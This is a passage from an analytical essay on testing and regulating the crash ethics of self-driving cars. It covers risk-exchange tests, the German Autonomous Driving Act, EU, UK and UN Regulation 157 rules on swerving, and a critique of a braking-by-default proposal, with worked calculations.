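Moving from the cyclist's side to the middle would reduce the cyclist's risk by 5 and increase the passenger's by only 1, so the path closest to the cyclist fails at both exchange rates. The path near the truck fails when k is 2 because it increases the passenger's risk too much for the amount it reduces the cyclist's.

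The exchange test also detects levelling down. In the van example, the better path would reduce the passenger's risk by 0.03 without increasing anyone else's. L is zero, so the car fails at any exchange rate, as long as δ is smaller than 0.03.

The tester should estimate the risks independently of the car, because a planner that underestimates risk would otherwise pass the test using its own estimates. Geisslinger describes one such error in his planner. When it predicts where another vehicle will go, it can assign some of the probability to areas beyond the edge of the road, where the vehicle is very unlikely to go. This leaves too little probability on the road, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. Counting crashes in simulation avoids this problem but works only for fairly large risks. To be 95% confident that the probability of a collision is below 1 in 100,000, a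 tester would need about 300,000 runs without a collision. For smaller risks, the tester needs a separate risk model that uses everyone's true positions.

Engineers can measure δ, but the other settings are value judgements. R_max determines how much danger people must tolerate so that others can travel, and the limit on delay determines how much time a car should give up to reduce that danger. With k = 1, a car must minimise total risk, while raising k lets it favour its passengers more or share risk more equally. Someone also has to decide how much worse death is than a serious injury, and whether the risk to a person who broke a traffic rule counts for less.

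Manufacturers could then choose their own weights, as long as their cars pass. If a regulator prescribed the Munich formula instead, it would also have to set the weights and the responsibility shares, and keep the weight for equality low enough to prevent levelling down. Geisslinger and colleagues want these values to come from a social consensus among all road users, and Kirchmair and Paulo, according to Hölzer, also think the public has to decide. Agreement may be difficult to reach. People in Geisslinger's survey showed no clear consensus when they had to choose between the lowest total risk and the least severe worst harm.

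## Legal versions of the principles and whether they can be tested

Germany settled some of these questions by law in 2021, when it added rules for driverless cars to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* describes these rules as the first comprehensive national law on autonomous driving. They apply to cars that need no driver within an approved area (level 4 automation).

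### What the German Act requires

Under section 1e(2), such a car must have an accident-avoidance system that:

- aims to avoid and reduce harm
- considers the importance of different legal interests when it cannot avoid harming one or another, and gives human life the highest priority
- does not weigh human lives any further by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one or another.

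A legal interest is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. The wording largely follows the German commission's code of 2017 and at least partly covers three of the four principles.

| Principle | Closest rule in the Act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | No weighting by personal characteristics | A list of the characteristics |
| Human life before animal life | Human life above all other legal interests | Any mention of animals |
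| Low casualties | Avoid and reduce harm | A measure of harm, and a rule on numbers of people |
| Obedience to traffic rules | None (the car itself must obey them) | Whether a pedestrian's breach affects their protection |

The most important gap in the Act is whether a car may choose whom to hit by counting people. Suppose it must hit either four people ahead or one person in the next lane. The size of a group isn't a personal characteristic, so the ban on weighting people by such characteristics doesn't stop the car from counting. The duty to reduce harm even seems to favour hitting the one person. But the commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another, and the Act neither repeats that ban nor lifts it. A manufacturer could therefore claim to comply whether it programs its cars to swerve towards the smaller group or to stay in their lane. Kirchmair writes of the "(non-)regulation"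 of moral dilemmas for this reason, and thinks the Act falls short as a model for other countries.

The accident-avoidance rules also do not specify whether a car may put its passengers first. Kirchmair objects to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety before that of others, such as pedestrians.

Lawmakers did consider passengers in another part of the Act, which requires a car to stop in the safest possible place when it can't safely or legally continue. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), defined this stopped state by the safety of other road users and third parties. The final Act added the car's occupants but doesn't rank the three groups.

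### What a tester could prove under the Act

Tang and colleagues' equal-treatment relation concerns how a car drives, whereas the Act concerns whether the system's design "provides for" weighting by personal characteristics. A car that hits more children because its detector misses them fails the relation but may well comply with this part of the Act. To prove a breach, a tester would probably have to find the weighting in the software. An end-to-end network contains no written rule, and it is unclear whether a learned pattern counts as something the system provides for.

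German law also requires cars to take age into account in ordinary driving. Section 1e(2) requires the car to comply with the traffic rules for drivers, under which drivers must slow down and be ready to brake around children, elderly people and people who need help. The car must therefore be more careful near a child at the kerb than near an adult, but must ignore age once it cannot avoid endangering somebody. A tester who applied the equal-treatment formula to everyday scenes would fail cars for obeying the law. A one-sided relation for avoidable crashes and a two-sided one for unavoidable crashes would fit German law much better.

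The Act doesn't make clear when one rule overrides the other. The priority for human life applies when the car can't avoid *harming* something (*Schädigung*), but the ban on weighting applies when it can't avoid *endangering* lives (*Gefährdung*). A car that passes between a cyclist and a truck slightly endangers both. Taken literally, the ban would cover how a car positions itself in everyday traffic, and the car could not give a child on a bicycle more room than an adult. A court would probably require a more serious danger, but the Act sets no threshold.

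The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit if the car meets the technical requirements and the manufacturer has made a binding declaration that it does. The manufacturer must also assess the risks and show how it did so. The Act itself contains no test scenes or pass marks for the accident-avoidance system.

The car's keeper has to store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, which are the events that moral testers care about, and investigators can use this data after a crash. The Act lists 13 types of data, including position, speed, acceleration and weather, but none expressly covers the people the car detected or the paths it rejected. In the Tempe crash, the record of the software's changing classifications showed why the car didn't brake. With only the listed data, an investigator could establish that a car swerved, but perhaps not whether it had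 recognised a person in either lane.

### The EU and UK rules

The German government presented its law as a stopgap until the EU harmonised the rules. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a model of fully automated vehicle gets type approval, the permission it needs before sale. In February, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) described the framework as "still in flux". The European Commission was planning to allow approval for unlimited series production, along with regulatory sandboxes and special corridors for automated driving.

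The regulation's technical annex contains much the same ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics. Unlike the German Act, it also requires that a car not put the protection of people inside it above the protection of people outside. The car's strategy for avoiding crashes should, under the annex, take account of how vulnerable other road users are. Like the German Act, the annex has no rule on the number of people at risk.

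A tester could check the rule on passengers with a version of the exchange test for risk. The car would fail if another path would have reduced the risk to people outside by more than it increased the risk to passengers. This assumes "not subordinate" means "given at least equal weight", which seems the most natural reading. The test still wouldn't settle Tang and colleagues' example of two pedestrians and two passengers, because equal weights produce a tie if both groups face the same risk.

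The EU's AI Act may eventually add requirements on equal treatment. Its duties for high-risk systems include checking training data for bias. *Trustworthy AI on the Road*, a 2026 chapter on the law of automated vehicles, explains that these duties apply to type-approved vehicles only through later implementing rules. If the Commission writes them into vehicle law, developers might have to look for gaps such as the one in detecting children.

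The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 is mainly a framework for later regulations. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with UN, EU and German rules and finds its approach to safety and risk the most consistent, though generic. Under the Act, as quoted in the review, a vehicle travels "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This allows for imperfect cars, but "acceptably low" still needs a number.

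The UK Act requires the government to set the general safety standard in a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Because this target concerns overall safety, a fleet could meet it while endangering children more than human drivers do, provided it protected adults much better.

### When a car may swerve

UN Regulation 157 is more specific about emergencies. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists while a person stays ready to take over (level 3). Hölzer argues that the difference between levels 3 and 4 hardly matters in an emergency, since asking a passenger to take over moments before a crash achieves nothing.

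According to Hölzer, paragraph 5.3.5 allows the car to take evasive action if the manoeuvre:

- is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking
- does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path
- does not force a vehicle in the target lane to slow down "unmanageably".

The regulation does set a numerical threshold for an emergency. WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features* quotes the regulation's definition of "imminent collision risk" as a collision that the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h, a car needs 77 metres to stop if it brakes at that rate, but only 43 metres if it can brake at 9 metres per second squared. An obstacle 60 metres ahead therefore creates an imminent collision risk even though the second car can still stop in time, so testers shouldn't take the term to mean an unavoidable collision.

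The three conditions are harder to measure.

| Condition | Possible check | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| At least as safe as braking | Run the scene again with a car that only brakes, and compare the risks | Whether to compare total risk or each group's risk |
| No collision in the predicted path | Repeat the swerve many times and count collisions | How likely a collision must be to count as predicted |
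| No unmanageable slowing | Calculate how hard the vehicle behind must brake | The hardest braking that is still manageable |

Whether a swerve passes the comparison with braking can depend on how the tester weighs the risks to different people. Suppose braking leaves the car's occupants with a 4% risk of serious injury and nobody else with any. Swerving would cut the occupants' risk to 1% but expose a driver in the next lane to a 1% risk. If the tester adds the risks together, the swerve passes, because the total falls from 4% to 2%. If swerving has to be at least as safe as braking for each group, it fails, because braking would put the other driver at no risk. This stricter reading would stop a car from shifting danger onto people who were safe, much as Lawlor's rule does.

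No number of runs can prove that a swerve never causes a collision, as the condition seems to require. The tester therefore needs a limit on how often swerves cause collisions, such as 1%, and enough runs without a collision to support it. Because the condition uses the word "predicted", a car may meet it and still hit a motorcyclist who appears from behind a van and whom no sensor could have seen.

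For the vehicle behind, the tester can calculate the braking it needs:

a = Δv² / (2(d − Δv · t))

Here Δv is how much faster the vehicle behind is travelling, d is the gap and t is its driver's reaction time. Suppose a self-driving car moves into the next lane at 20 metres per second, ahead of a car doing 30, and the other driver takes one second to react. With a gap of 35 metres, the other driver must brake at 2 metres per second squared, which is easy, but a gap of 20 metres requires hard braking at 5 metres per second squared. The condition doesn't define how much braking is unmanageable, and the answer may differ on a wet road or for a loaded truck.

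### Who supplies the missing numbers

If the law doesn't set these numbers, the manufacturer has to, because a planner can't run without them. *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair, 2025) bases its criticism of German and EU rules on this point. It analyses what the law requires of a car in three traffic scenarios where ethical, legal and practical claims conflict. It argues that the rules use abstract language meant for human readers and don't account for a car's imperfect perception or the uncertainty of its predictions. Someone has to translate that language into numbers and logic, and the paper argues that the rules leave too much open to meaningfully guide or limit what the car does. It concludes that private companies end up making ethical decisions that affect public safety, and argues that the law should not allow this.

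An invented case shows how this can happen even with the Act's clearest rule, the priority of human life. A car comes upon a dark shape lying in the road, too close to stop. It can drive over the shape or steer into a row of empty parked cars, which carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing its passenger. If the shape is a person, driving over it has a 50% chance of killing them. Three manufacturers all say that they put human life first:

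- A's cars act on the most likely classification.
- B's cars treat a shape as a person if the chance that it is one is at least 5%.
- C's cars choose the path with the fewest expected deaths.

| Estimated chance that the shape is a person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Drives over it | Steers away | Steers away |
| 1% | Drives over it | Drives over it | Steers away |
| 0.1% | Drives over it | Drives over it | Drives over it |

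A's policy looks reckless at 8%, but the Act doesn't say how likely it must be that a person is there before the priority applies. Ordinary traffic law is also imprecise. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* reports that companies interpret ambiguous expressions in the law differently, so their cars behave differently.

A regulator that prescribed C's rule would also have to check the probabilities it relies on, because they come from the manufacturer's own perception software. If the software reported a 0.1% chance that a shape was a person when the true chance was 8%, C's cars could drive over people while following the rule perfectly. The regulator would have to check, for example, that about 8% of the shapes given an 8% chance of being a person really are people.

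This is one reason to give engineers more freedom. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which advises on such rules, argue that requirements should set a vehicle's performance without prescribing how it operates. In the example, a performance rule might use a fixed set of scenes with a dummy lying in the road and limit how often a car may hit it. Engineers could meet the rule with better sensors, lower speeds or a different planner. Nolte and colleagues add that overregulation could put manufacturers at a disadvantage against those in the United States, who certify their own vehicles.

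These arguments support rules about results, but not vague ones. Mattas and colleagues also want requirements to be testable and verifiable, and "the highest priority" is neither until someone adds a number. Vagueness doesn't necessarily help manufacturers either. Nolte and colleagues find that the German rules sometimes assume a complete absence of risk and sometimes only the absence of unreasonable risk, and say that it may take court cases to settle what the rules mean. For example, a car must refuse a manoeuvre suggested by its remote supervisor if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. If any risk at all counted as endangerment, the car would have to refuse nearly every suggestion.

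Part of the German framework has changed since that review. Germany amended the ordinance that implements the Act, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), in May 2026.

A better argument for broad wording is that nobody has agreed on the numbers yet, and a bad number in a regulation would affect every fleet at once. Until there is agreement, Nolte and colleagues want regulations to encourage developers to document the reasons for their trade-offs. Regulators could then see that A, B and C had made different choices, and ask A to justify driving over something with an 8% chance of being a person.

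### Braking by default

Hölzer proposes a simpler rule that would make many of these numbers unnecessary. In a crash scenario, the car should brake by default and not swerve. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A car may swerve only if it can reliably estimate the extra risk this creates, and that risk is acceptable.
2. Current systems often can't do this. Other road users may react unpredictably, the car may not have detected all of them, and leaving the road adds further dangers such as rolling over.
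3. Braking involves less uncertainty and adds no further uncontrollable risks.
4. Until cars can manage the uncertainty of swerving, they should therefore brake.

He finds support for this in both Regulation 157 and the German Act, since a swerve can't be shown to reduce harm unless the car can predict the result. He also argues that most dilemmas on the road would arise because somebody broke the law, and that it seems wrong to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger.

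His philosophical argument is that nobody has convincingly explained why it is permissible to redirect a runaway trolley, and that Thomson later gave up the view that a bystander may do so. This seems less relevant to cars, because a car that is about to hit somebody is more like the driver in Foot's original case than a bystander.

The weakest premise is that braking adds no uncontrollable risk. Hard braking can cause a crash from behind, and automated vehicles already seem to be struck from behind more often than other cars. At high speeds, braking can also be much less effective than steering. The distance needed to stop grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to steer around something grows only in proportion to it:

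stopping distance = v² / 2a

steering distance = v · √(2y / a_side)

Here y is how far the car must move sideways and a_side is its sideways acceleration. The table assumes that the car reacts instantly and brakes at 9 metres per second squared, and that y is 2 metres and a_side is 6 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to steer around |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 7 m |
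| 100 km/h | 43 m | 23 m |

Suppose a motorist steps out from behind a broken-down van on a motorway, 30 metres ahead of a self-driving car doing 100 km/h. The next lane is empty, and the car's sensors have a clear view of it. The car would hit the motorist at about 55 km/h if it only braked, but would miss them if it steered into that lane. The swerve appears to meet all three conditions in Regulation 157, but the regulation's paragraph on evasive action permits the swerve without requiring it, so a car that always brakes could never violate that paragraph. Such a car might still breach the German duty to avoid and reduce harm.

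Hölzer calls braking a default and ties it to what cars can't yet do, so he could accept an exception here. Someone would then have to define how certain the car must be that the lane is empty, which is one of the missing numbers.

A braking default also shifts risk from people in neighbouring lanes, and often from the passengers, to whoever is straight ahead. That seems fair when the person ahead has run into the road, but the two pedestrians in Tang and colleagues' opening example are on a zebra crossing and have done nothing wrong.

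A braking default would also suit carmakers, including Hölzer's employer, Mercedes-Benz, because a car that only brakes is easier to build and probably easier to defend in court than one that swerves into a bystander. This is a reason to check his premises carefully, though the uncertainty he describes is real.

A car that only brakes would do well on some moral tests and badly on others. If it brakes for everyone it detects, it passes the equal-treatment test as long as it detects them equally well. But if it can't stop in time for a pedestrian straight ahead, it hits the pedestrian, even when it could safely have steered towards a boar in the next lane. That result is hard to reconcile with the German Act's priority for human life.
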